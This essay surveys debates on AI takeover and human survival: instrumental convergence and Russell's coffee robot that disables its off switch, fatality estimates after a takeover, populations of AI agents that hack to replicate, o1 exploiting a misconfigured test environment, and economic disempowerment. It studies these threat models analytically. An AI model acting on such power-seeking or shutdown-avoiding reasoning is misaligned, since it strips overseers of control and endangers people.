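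Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, treats mutualism as something that institutions have to maintain. In the model, people and AI systems supply each other's needs on physical, psychological and social levels, and governance stabilises the relationship. In the simulations, well-governed mutualism leads to stable coexistence with hardly any domination. Too little or too much governance can lead to domination, restricted development, or an arrangement that brings little benefit but is hard to leave. Chakraborty chose the equations and did not fit them to data, so the results cannot show how likely coexistence is. They do illustrate a weakness in the critic's argument, in which agents tend to settle into mutualism by themselves.

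### Ecological indicators of risk

Ecology may be more useful for detecting danger than for predicting how humans and machines will end up. Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ecology of AI Risk*, propose assessing the risk from AI with indicators taken from theoretical ecology, and derive three of them from models of populations and ecosystems. The competition equations above also yield an indicator, the ratio

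αK_M / K_H

which compares what the machines would use at full strength with what is available to humans. In the example with α at 0.05 the ratio is 0.5, and in the example with α at 0.15 it is 1.5. Humans die out when it is above 1, apart from the exception for a large β. Nobody can measure α for the real economy, but the shares of electricity, fresh water and farmland that go to data centres would give a rough idea of the direction. A rising share could give warning before people went short, whether the machines or their owners were responsible for it.

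*Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) models an earlier stage, in which a population of AI agents either establishes itself or dies out. The agents attempt the hacking tasks needed to set up more agents. Successful attempts bring in resources and new members, while defences cause losses. A larger population can do more useful computation to find a way in, so the population grows if it is above a critical size and otherwise shrinks. Similar Allee effects may have helped to drive the Neanderthals extinct, but here humans would want the population to stay below the threshold.

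If the model is roughly right, a developer who tests ten agents and finds nothing alarming has learned little about what ten thousand would do. *Ecology of AI Agents* therefore recommends increasing the number of agents gradually and testing at each stage how their abilities grow with their numbers. It presents its model as a toy theory that cannot precisely predict what real agents will do, so nobody yet knows where the threshold lies or whether the 1,200 agents in OpenAI's July test were near it.

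## Theories of why a dominant AI would kill or spare humans

Mountain gorillas are recovering because enough people want them alive. If machines became dominant, human survival might similarly depend on the machines' goals. We cannot infer those goals from fossils or colonial records, and no dominant machine exists to study. The argument therefore relies on theory about what a capable machine would have reason to do with almost any goal, and about how likely its goals are to include some concern for people.

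### Why different goals favour the same means

A machine whose only goal is to prove theorems can prove more of them with more computers. It will prove none if somebody dismantles it, and few if somebody changes its goal to composing music. It therefore has reason to gather computers, stay in working order and keep its goal. The same reasoning applies to a machine whose goal is to cure diseases or make paperclips.

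Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, gave this argument its modern form. He warned that a system with harmless goals may still do harm, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", including drives to improve themselves, protect themselves, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. By a drive, he meant a tendency that is present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it.

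The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the argument into two theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a machine will not become kind simply by becoming more intelligent. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these are useful to all of them. John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, explains that all agents are likely to pursue something if it is likely to help them achieve their final goals, whatever those are, across a wide range of environments.

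Orthogonality is only a claim about which goals are possible, so it leaves open which goals training will produce. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to test how strong instrumental convergence is. He imagines an agent with randomly selected desires and works out which choices would be rational for it. He finds that such an agent would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance and choices that preserve its present desires. This gives Bostrom some support, but it falls far short of establishing his later claim that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating superintelligence. Developers also don't select goals at random, and their choices could make the danger smaller or larger than in Gallow's model.

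### Whether intelligence brings a drive to dominate

The neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun rejected the fear of power-seeking machines in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article for Scientific American. They argued that intelligence is a means of reaching goals and does not supply the goals. Animals have an instinct to survive because natural selection favoured those that had one. Intelligence also helped our primate ancestors dominate one another, so people came to associate intelligence with dominance. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve such instincts.

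Zador and LeCun also cite other intelligent animals. Orangutans live largely alone, and female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy. Male elephants do fight for dominance, so Zador and LeCun suggest that testosterone explains such behaviour better than intelligence does.

Bostrom could accept nearly all of this, since he also argues, in his orthogonality thesis, that intelligence does not determine a system's goals. The evidence from elephants concerns animals that seek dominance for its own sake, whereas a theorem-proving machine could take over a data centre only to use the computers to prove theorems.

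*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves a public Facebook exchange in which Stuart Russell described a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions to maximise its total reward. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. With some probability p, however small, a human will switch it off first, but the robot can press a button that switches off the human. The robot delivers the coffee with probability 1 − p if it leaves the human alone, and always delivers it if it presses the button. Pressing the button is therefore the best policy, and the robot can find it without hatred or a survival instinct.

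LeCun and Zador answered that nobody would build the robot this way. LeCun would put safeguards into its objective, as car makers fit brakes, and he would make the objective easy to change when something went wrong. He would also build machines designed only to stop dangerous ones, and thought they would always win against a general-purpose machine with similar computing power. Zador added that attacking people is risky because they may retaliate. Both points fit into Russell's model. Let the coffee be worth 1, let K be a penalty for harming the human, and let q be the probability that other people stop the robot after it attacks. Pressing the button is then the better choice only if

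p > q + K

Russell's result is correct for the model he defined, but a modest safeguard reverses it. If the robot has a 1% chance of being switched off and the penalty is 0.05, it leaves the human alone even when nobody would retaliate.

However, a penalty covers only the harms its designers thought of. The same robot might lock the kitchen door or hide its off switch. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot could put an impenetrable force field around the switch, so it would not need to kill anyone. Russell replied that people are trying to avoid that too. Zador's suggestion is a reason to doubt premise 5, that a more capable rival destroys those who lose dominance to it. But in making it he concedes premise 4, because people who cannot switch off an all-powerful machine have lost control of it. His point about retaliation also fails once machines are dominant, since q is then close to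 zero.

Russell argued that people already give powerful systems the wrong objectives, such as maximising clicks. LeCun, who worked at Facebook, replied that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, which to him showed that people correct such mistakes. Russell took the change as proof that people make such mistakes in the first place. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, added a point in Russell's favour, that as systems become more powerful, each mistake does more harm and leaves less time for correction. He suspected that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem and Russell was not.

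TurnTrout complains in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that the participants should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy for a system, or that training will produce power-seeking behaviour. This seems right, since Russell had shown that power-seeking can happen and LeCun that it need not.

LeCun also objected in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous. That objection is now out of date, because AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but people later stopped them, as LeCun would have expected.

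### How people could die after a takeover

Suppose that correction fails and misaligned AI systems take over. Instrumental convergence helps explain why they would want power, but is much less useful for predicting what they would do with eight billion powerless people. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt distinguishes three causes of death: killing that helps the AI systems seize or keep power, industrial expansion that destroys the human habitat, and a wish to harm people.

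Killing for power is most likely when the machines are only just strong enough to win. A weak AI might threaten or kill large numbers of people because it has no surer way to defeat them, while a much stronger one could take over with hardly any deaths. Sparing people could even help it to keep human allies for a while. Failed attempts could also kill many people, and more rogue systems would mean more chances that one of them would benefit from a pandemic. (Whether any AI could physically kill everyone is a separate question.)

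Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks an AI would still have reason to kill humans as a threat after it took over. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real rival to the first, and that killing them would be easier than watching them forever. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to well below one in a billion. Another commenter noted that several superintelligent police per person would use little energy compared with the person's own body. If they are right, the threat from humans is a much weaker motive for killing them after a takeover than during one.

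Industrial expansion could kill people even if no machine decided to kill them. Machines that kept building factories and power stations might heat the planet until the oceans boiled, or break down living things for energy and materials. Soares adds that if they enclosed the Sun to collect its light, Earth would freeze. Christiano finds it much more plausible that the by-products of rapid industrialisation would ruin the climate first.

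An active wish to harm people seems the least likely of the three causes. Humans are prominent in training, so an AI could end up with odd preferences about them, such as wanting to alter their minds. It might also hurt people to threaten another being that cared about them. Greenblatt considers such motives possible but unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its aims would probably settle on ones less specific than the condition of the humans now alive.

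### What it would cost to spare humans

For the machines, the main drawback of sparing people would be delay, because they would have to slow their expansion or pause it while they moved people into shelters. Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. Christiano also guesses that it would be closer to a month than a year.

A rough calculation shows why so short a delay would cost almost nothing. Suppose that machines leaving today could eventually reach everything within about 16 billion light years, and that each year of waiting shortens this distance by about one light year. The volume within reach grows with the cube of the distance, so a delay of one year loses a share of about

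3 × 1 / 16,000,000,000 ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁰

or one part in five billion. A delay of a month would lose one part in 60 billion. These figures fit Greenblatt's estimate that keeping people alive would cost the machines well under a billionth of the resources they could ultimately reach.

That share of the AI's resources might let people survive in shelters on a ruined planet. Preserving Earth as well would take more, though probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads, working digital copies of particular people's minds, might take closer to a trillionth.

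Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year in total. People willingly spend far more than that on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well, and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. So if a dominant AI had motives as varied as ours, even a faint concern for humans might be enough for it to spare them.

### Why a low price is not a reason

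Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues against a simpler form of this reassurance, that machines will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he imagines a superintelligence that builds a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors around the Sun. To keep Earth lit, it would have to leave a hole and give up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. The same share of Bernard Arnault's fortune, then $170 billion, is $77. Arnault would hardly notice losing $77, but he will not send it to a stranger unless he also wants to.

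Rich people do give money away, but Yudkowsky argues that even if Arnault gave $77 each to random causes until his money ran out, he would fund fewer than three billion of the far larger number of possible causes. A machine's causes would be unlikely to include keeping humans alive unless something about its goals favoured humans in particular.

If a machine does care about humans, the size of the solar system also makes no difference, because Earth alone receives enough sunlight to keep them alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Yudkowsky is therefore right that a large universe does not protect humans from a machine that doesn't care about them. Greenblatt agrees that a fully dominant AI with no reason to keep people alive would kill them all.

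A dominant AI would trade sunlight for human work only if humans could use that sunlight to produce more of what the AI valued than it could produce itself. Yudkowsky compares offering this trade to trying to sell the billionaire Bernard Arnault a biscuit for $77 when he can buy one elsewhere for less. Whether law could protect people whose work is worth so little is a question for economics.

The example also assumes that some machine would want all the sunlight. Yudkowsky argues that developers will keep building systems that try hard to solve difficult problems, because those systems earn the most. He cites OpenAI's model o1, which took a hacking test in which the target computer had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control program, and used it to start a new copy of the target that revealed the answer. He adds that a lazy AI might build a hard-working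 one to save itself effort.

The o1 episode is good evidence that training can make a system persist at a task, but not that a system would seek resources without limit, because o1 was looking for a specific answer and had no further use for the network once it found it. Yudkowsky's stronger point is that one system among many that did seek resources without limit would be enough, if the others could not or did not stop it.

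### Whether machines would care a little

The dispute is therefore about whether machines that had taken over would still care slightly about people. Christiano could accept a probability as low as 50% that they would, but not 10%. Minds form preferences in messy ways, and he sees many ways an AI could come to care a little about the civilisation that created it. He knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that makes complete indifference nearly certain.

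Soares believes making an AI care about humans even a tiny bit, in a way that would last as it became more capable and reflected, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. In *Niceness is unnatural*, he traces human kindness to the particular way evolution built human minds. Kindness was only loosely connected with reproductive success, and evolution could have produced something else that worked as well. A mind with a very different history would probably have something in its place that we would not recognise as kindness.

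In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect that even if an AI devoted a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want", its other preferences would distort this one. An AI that liked humans might edit them into something it liked better, just as human conservationists who could redesign nature might remove the parasites that eat animals alive. It might grant every wish until someone wished for the end of humanity, or govern people forever by the values of the 2020s. It might also count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, because they are the most numerous.

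These are good reasons to doubt that slight care would give people a future they wanted, but weaker reasons to expect extinction, since people living under the frozen morality of the 2020s would still be alive. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether machines would care "in the way that matters", which for them requires more than survival. Humans edited by an AI are harder to classify. Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI changes them drastically without their informed consent, so he and Yudkowsky could agree about what would happen to them and still disagree about how likely people are to avoid it.

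Whether an AI that "cares a little" about humans would spare them also depends on how much it values them relative to everything else it wants. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes describes an AI that loses 1 unit of value for each human it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it uses for its own purposes. For this AI, killing eight billion people is as bad as losing eight million stars. The commenter expects such an AI to slow its expansion to spare them. But if 10 billion galaxies are within reach, each with 100 billion stars, the calculation above implies that a year's delay would lose about 200 billion stars, so this AI would wait only about 20 minutes. If sparing humans took longer than that, it would kill everyone, because even a tiny share of the universe contains an enormous number of stars.

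Greenblatt measures small motives as shares of the AI's resources rather than as fixed amounts, and calls a motive large if it exceeds one part in a thousand. An AI willing to give up a billionth of whatever it had could wait months to spare humans. Humans have preferences of both kinds. Someone who gives a tenth of her income to charity gives more as she gets richer, while someone who values an old barn at $10,000 will refuse $5,000 to demolish it but accept a million, however rich she is. Nobody knows which kind of preference training tends to produce. The argument that an AI would spare humans because doing so takes a tiny share of its resources depends on the AI caring about shares rather than fixed amounts.

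### When a small motive fails

Even an AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources to spare humans might kill them if sparing them required a larger sacrifice. Impatience could make the sacrifice larger. If an AI discounts the future by 1% a year, and sparing humans delays its plans by a month, it loses about 0.08% of everything it values, which is more than 800,000 times a billionth. This discount rate would seem modest to a human investor. Greenblatt points out that most kinds of impatience also make a takeover less likely, because an impatient AI gains less from power it will only enjoy later and has more reason to accept a deal with humans now.

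An AI could lose much more by sparing humans if it is competing with other AIs. Suppose two AIs start with equal industries that double every month. If one pauses for a month to protect people, its rival becomes twice as large, and the AI that paused drops from half of the total to a third. Both would be better off if they agreed to pause together, but they may be unable to trust each other, or may already be at war. Christiano considers such conflict the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Soares doubts that AIs would fight over resources for long, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead quickly.

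An AI might also want people to survive but never get around to arranging it, which Greenblatt thinks is plausible but unlikely. Human organisations are notoriously bad at small, cheap tasks unrelated to their main work, even when they want them done. A machine industry big enough to threaten the oceans might be better at such tasks.

A weak motive to spare humans would also do little to prevent deaths during the takeover. If killing a billion people noticeably improves an AI's chance of winning, sparing them means giving up far more than a billionth of what it stands to gain, so only a strong concern for people would stop it.

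### Payment from outside

An AI with no concern for people might still keep them alive if someone else rewarded it for doing so. The most straightforward trading partners would be aliens who valued human survival. Astronomers have not established that aliens exist, and in Robin Hanson's model of expanding civilisations the first meeting is hundreds of millions of years away. An AI would therefore have to preserve humans long before it knew whether anyone would reward it.

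A dominant AI might also preserve humans in an unwelcome form. Soares accepts that an AI could plausibly record people's brain-states and sell them to aliens, but most people who ask whether they will survive are not hoping for that. Greenblatt counts an upload made without consent as a death, unless the person would be content with it on reflection.

Other proposals rely on acausal trade, in which two agents who can never communicate each predict what the other would do, and each keeps its side of a bargain because of that prediction. In Christiano's example, a civilisation that stayed in control of its machines could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated their makers, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that had really won could not rule out that it was in such a simulation.

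Even a small chance of being in a test could give the AI reason to spare people. Suppose the AI puts that chance at one in a million, and the reward for kindness is 1% of a universe. The expected reward is a hundred-millionth of a universe, ten times the billionth of a universe it might give up by sparing people. This argument works only if the AI reasons this way and no equally likely simulator would reward the opposite behaviour. A related idea is evidential cooperation in large worlds, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence about the choices of similar agents far away. Soares said this idea had seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he looked at it closely.

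A more practical difficulty, according to the commenter on Greenblatt's notes, is that kind aliens would also have to mind the loss of humans in particular, so much that a trillion happy beings elsewhere would not make up for it. Anyone who hopes for payment from human civilisations in other branches of a quantum multiverse has to assume that enough of them survived to have something to offer, which the commenter doubts.

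### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt combines these considerations into a numerical estimate. He calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative, and the numbers are his own judgements. He defines "takeover" and "extinction" more narrowly than people usually do. Power that AIs buy from humans does not count towards a takeover if the AIs largely keep their side of the deals. Extinction means that every human in the universe is dead within 300 years because of the takeover. People who agree to become uploads do not count as dead, and an informed choice by humanity to die out or become something else does not count as extinction.

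He begins with industrial expansion. He puts the chance that AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive at 85%, whether they care themselves or someone pays them, and the chance that such a motive fails at 20%. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is therefore

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

which he rounds to 70%. He also sees a 30% chance of a large motive, which would overcome most of the obstacles, so he lowers the failure rate from 20% to 15%. This raises the result to about 72% and leaves 28% in which nothing restrains the expansion. Some AIs may not want to expand quickly at all, so he settles on a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity. This includes a 15% chance that it kills everyone, for which he shows no separate calculation.

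He then adds the other causes:

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| Active motives to harm people | 4% | 8% chance that many people die |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

The figures for the takeover itself assume that expansion has not already killed everyone. The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, and Greenblatt gives a total of about 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects around 35% of people to die. The expected share of people now alive who die is therefore

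0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

or about half. That is an average over very different outcomes, some with hardly any deaths and some with no survivors.

All of these figures are conditional on a takeover. Someone who put the chance of a takeover at 10% and accepted Greenblatt's numbers would put the chance of extinction by this route at 2.5% and the chance that humans survive without power at 7.5%. Greenblatt also regards survival without power as a very bad outcome.

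The commenter accepts the general structure of the argument but gives at most a 10 to 15% chance that the AIs would have even a slight reason to spare people. He assigns about 1% to preferences left over from training, 1% to trade with other branches, and 5 to 10% to aliens. He thinks giving an AI real concern for humans would take so much success at alignment that a takeover probably wouldn't happen. If an AI did take over with some of its training intact, he expects it would prefer crude simulated humans who praise it all day.

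Greenblatt holds that a fully dominant AI with no reason to spare people would kill them all, so the commenter's figure implies a roughly 85 to 90% chance of extinction, before allowing for AIs that don't want to expand. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider extinction overwhelmingly likely, though in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* they deny that their book's title expresses complete certainty. They compare the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might just possibly save the friend.

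Most of the difference between the 25% and 90% estimates of extinction after an AI takeover comes from disagreement about how likely the AI is to have some small reason to keep people alive. Greenblatt says he ran out of time to discuss his reasons for his estimate in detail, and the commenter doesn't explain most of his reasoning about aliens. Nobody has observed an AI with effectively all power, and behaviour in training is a doubtful guide because a system under supervision has other reasons to be nice. Neither the 85% nor the 10% estimate of the chance that the AI has a reason to spare people deserves much confidence. A reader who finds both arguments plausible would probably put the risk of extinction after a takeover somewhere between 25% and 90%.

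## Economic models of humans whose work is no longer needed

Yudkowsky doubts that people could trade their work for even a little sunlight from a machine that had taken over. People could face a similar problem without any takeover. If machines did every job better and more cheaply, people in an ordinary market might be unable to afford food. Humans would then lose their dominance, and perhaps their lives, even though each machine did exactly what its owner wanted.

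### Why the better producer still trades

Suppose that in a day a machine can design 30 circuits or repair 30 bicycles, while a person can design one circuit or repair ten bicycles. The machine is better at both jobs, but both can gain by trading. If the person repairs five bicycles in exchange for one circuit, she gets the circuit for half a day's work instead of a full day's. The machine gets five repairs for a circuit it designed in the time it would need to repair one bicycle.

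A producer's opportunity cost is the value of what it gives up to make something, and it has a comparative advantage in whatever it can make at a lower opportunity cost than others. Even someone who is worse than everyone else at everything has a comparative advantage in something.

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith (2024) bases his defence of human jobs on this principle. He supposes that an AI could use a certain amount of computing power to provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or electrical engineering worth $2,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. Society gets $2,200 of value if the doctor sees the patient and the AI does the engineering, but only $1,000 if the AI sees the patient. Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but he thinks most people could still have well-paid jobs, because a society that AI had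 made very rich would readily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

Smith's defence assumes that AI faces a limit that humans don't, because AI needs computing power, which is always finite, and human work uses none. He argues that no amount of computing power would remove this protection, because a richer society would find more valuable things for AI to do, which would raise the opportunity cost of using it for anything else.

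### When machines are cheap to copy

That argument fails if manufacturers can keep up with demand. When a day of machine time sells for more than it costs to supply, somebody has reason to build another machine, and competition pushes the price down towards the cost.

Suppose that machines are scarce and circuits are lucrative, so a day of machine time costs $600. Ten bicycle repairs take a third of a machine's day and cost $200, so a shop would pay a person up to $200 to do them. Manufacturers then add machines until a day of machine time costs only $30, enough to cover hardware, electricity and upkeep. The ten repairs now cost $10, and no shop will pay a person more than that. In general, a person's daily wage w cannot exceed

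w ≤ c / m

where c is the daily cost of a machine and m is the number of people whose work it can do. If food and shelter cost $20 a day, she is $10 short every day. She still has a comparative advantage in repairs, and working for $10 is still better than earning nothing.

Matthew Barnett (2025) makes the same objection in general form in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, arguing that comparative advantage shows that both sides gain from trade, but not that humans gain enough to eat. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, a direct reply to Smith, also objects that the principle relies on simplifying assumptions that fail far from the conditions it was made for.

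Copying seems to be getting cheaper. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a service that costs $260 a day would cost $20 a day after one year. Epoch AI also estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones. These figures cover software but not the hands a machine would also need to repair bicycles.

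Cheap machines would also make food cheaper, because they could farm and build. But they could not make more land, and Barnett's own model starts from this limit.

### Land, energy and the floor under wages

Barnett assumes an AGI that can replace people in all work, including physical work and any new jobs that appear. He uses a standard equation for an economy's output:

Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ · Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

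Here A is the level of technology, L is labour by humans and machines, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land or any other essential resource that investment cannot increase. Employers pay each worker what one more worker would add to output. If labour and capital both grow by a factor s while technology and land stay the same, wages change by a factor of

s⁻ᶜ

With c at 0.1, a thousandfold increase in labour and capital would cut wages in half, unless technology also doubled. Barnett thinks technology may well outpace this effect on wages for many years, since machines would also do research. But he argues that this cannot last, because productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

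Scarce farmland kept most people poor before the Industrial Revolution too, but wages then had a floor. If they fell too low, workers starved, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. Machines that can replace every worker remove this floor, because more machines can replace the people who die. Wages could then fall as far as the cost of running a machine. Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance of human wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

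Smith accepts much of this. He reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* with clarifications two years after it first appeared, and said that many readers had thought he was promising good jobs when he had only called them possible. Comparative advantage protects people if the scarce input is one that only AI uses, but both people and data centres need energy and land. The owners of AI might bid up energy prices until others could not afford fuel or even food. Smith doubts this will happen, partly because chip factories are hard to build and their cost has tended to double every four years. He still favours laws to limit how much land and energy data centres can use. He and Barnett therefore agree that the danger lies in competition for shared resources, as it does when species compete.

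Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale and a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, is more optimistic about wages. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that computers can do all useful work with a finite amount of computing power, that computing power grows without limit, and that markets are competitive. Restrepo calls work a "bottleneck" if the economy needs more of it to keep growing, and "supplementary" if growth can continue with a fixed supply. Producing energy and advancing science are examples of bottleneck work, while hospitality and the arts are supplementary. In this model, machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, but some supplementary work may remain entirely human because the computing power has better uses.

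As in the bicycle example, nobody earns more than the cost of the computing needed to replicate their work. Total wages therefore stop growing while the economy keeps growing. By Restrepo's figures, a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁸ operations per second, and the world's computers might eventually perform 10⁵⁴. Eight billion brains would then supply less than one part in 10²⁶ of all computing power, and labour's share of income would be about as small.

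Workers can still earn a good living when wages are a tiny share of an enormous economy. Restrepo proves that, in his model, total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If 1% of the workforce, with the usual mix of skills, moved to a zone without AGI and worked as people did before, they would produce as much as 1% of the workforce used to. In an efficient economy this move cannot raise total output, so these workers must already be earning at least that much. People with very low wages could leave their jobs and grow food for one another.

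But they would need fields, and the owners of machines might outbid them. Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails if the economy depends on other scarce inputs, though he expects AGI to help expand supplies of land and energy. Even if those inputs stay scarce, he argues, the total of wages and returns to land would still rise, and "we" own the land. That would not help a tenant whose pay falls while her rent rises, because the gains would go to her landlord.

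Rising wages would not mean that workers are safe either. The economist Anton Korinek expects AI to raise wages until automation reaches some threshold and then make them collapse, according to the summary of his talk in *The economics of transformative AI*. Restrepo's model can also produce sudden drops in wages when computing power is plentiful and automation is limited by a lack of better algorithms. As long as one essential task needs people, those who can do it may earn a great deal, but they lose that premium once a machine can do it.

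### The comparison with horses

The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around the First World War and only about 3 million by 1960. Their numbers fell even though horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things and their food was getting cheaper. Smith explains that the scarce resources were urban land for stables and the time of the people who cared for the horses, both of which became more profitable in other uses once motor vehicles arrived. *On comparative advantage and AGI* concludes that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level.

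The comparison with horses is sound as a warning about demand for human work, but much weaker as a prediction that people will die. Horses owned nothing and could not vote. When a horse's work lost its value, feeding it became a pure expense for its owner, who also decided whether it would breed. Pensioners, by contrast, often live for decades after they stop working because they have savings or a legal claim to part of what others produce.

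Many people are closer to the horse's position than to the shareholder's. By common estimates, the poorer half of the world's adults own only about 2% of its wealth.

### Living without wages

None of these economists predicts mass starvation. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect that full automation will make wages collapse but leave most people much better off, because people also have income from investments and other sources. A person living on $20 a day needs $7,300 a year, which $146,000 of capital would provide at a 5% return after inflation.

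Governments could support people who own no capital. Giving $7,300 a year to all eight billion people would cost about $58 trillion, roughly half of what the world now produces. If machines made the economy ten times larger and living costs stayed the same, the same payments would take about 5% of output. Restrepo suggests paying a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource like land and sharing the returns. Smith suggests taxing the owners of AI. Any such scheme would require new taxes, since existing tax systems rely heavily on income from work. A country with no data centres or AI companies would have little to tax, so its people might depend on the generosity of foreigners.

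People are therefore likely to have enough to live on as long as others honour their claims, such as pensions and company shares. Courts and police enforce these claims today, and governments have reason to keep enforcing them because they need citizens' work, taxes and cooperation. If machines supplied all three, governments would have less reason to do so.

Owners can also lose power without anyone confiscating their property. Someone whose wealth grows by 2% a year while the economy grows by 20% loses half her share of the economy in a little over four years. She can still afford to eat, but she has less and less influence over what the economy does. The researcher Beren Millidge gives the example of the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting from a strong position.

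### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites this example in arguing that all these protections could fail together, without a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a bid for power by the machines. The paper observes that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy. The other reason is that these systems cannot function without people, and so have to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing to take part, though this dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

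The economic argument is that as income moves away from workers, companies will produce less for them and more for whoever receives that income instead. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of output, so what gets produced depends largely on what workers want to buy. A company that has humans approve every decision may lose to one that lets AI decide faster. Employers also pay payroll taxes and obey safety laws for people but not for machines. Once people expect machines to take over an occupation, they have less reason to train for it, which makes automation even more attractive.

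So far, culture has depended on people to spread it. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most ideas, a harmful one could spread however badly its human followers fared. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in "Sydney", the hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. News stories and posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and some unrelated models now imitate the personality after a few lines of prompting.

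States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers, and these people can refuse orders or revolt. "Rentier states", which are funded by oil or similar revenue, depend less on their citizens and are often less responsive to them. A state funded by taxes on AI companies could depend on its citizens even less, since machines could also do the work of its officials and police.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to repair another often just moves the problem. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can eat, but they now get their money from a government that no longer depends on them. If it also regulates AI-made culture to protect them from manipulation, it gains power over what they hear. Giving citizens more direct control of the state would leave it more exposed to whatever the machines had persuaded them to believe.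 Companies that profit from automation can also spend the proceeds on lobbying and advertising against any limits.

People could stay prosperous but lose their influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Whether this would count as human survival depends on the definition. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic necessities. Machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, markets stop supplying things that only humans need, and the infrastructure for those things decays. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar process, in which widespread use of AI takes people's jobs until they cannot afford to survive. A famine would normally bring down a government or wreck the economy that caused it, but a state and an economy that ran without people could continue. Because the process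 would be global and permanent, Kulveit and colleagues think it could plausibly end in extinction.

The last step seems to me the weakest. An economy large enough to price everyone out of food could feed them all with a tiny part of its output, so every owner, government and machine with the means to help would have to refuse. Hunger also kills unevenly, and some people could keep farming land that nobody else wanted, unless the machines took or poisoned it too. The argument supports permanent disempowerment much better than it supports extinction.

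One reply to that conclusion is that people would notice what was happening and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that competition discourages restraint, since a country that refuses to automate may become poorer and weaker than its rivals. Another reply is that people could use AI to defend their interests, with a loyal AI adviser for every citizen. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing such advisers but deny that loyal machines would be enough, because a company's perfectly obedient AI would still help it replace workers and lobby governments.

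Another objection is that if humans own all the companies, the profits still go to humans, whose wishes still direct production. Most people might lose their influence, but only to other humans, as in the dominance doctrine. For humanity as a whole to lose control, machines must acquire property, or owners must stop making real decisions about theirs. Kulveit and colleagues expect some of both, because machines will work too fast and on too large a scale for people to supervise. This seems plausible for a trading firm, but less so for an owner who can demand a dividend.

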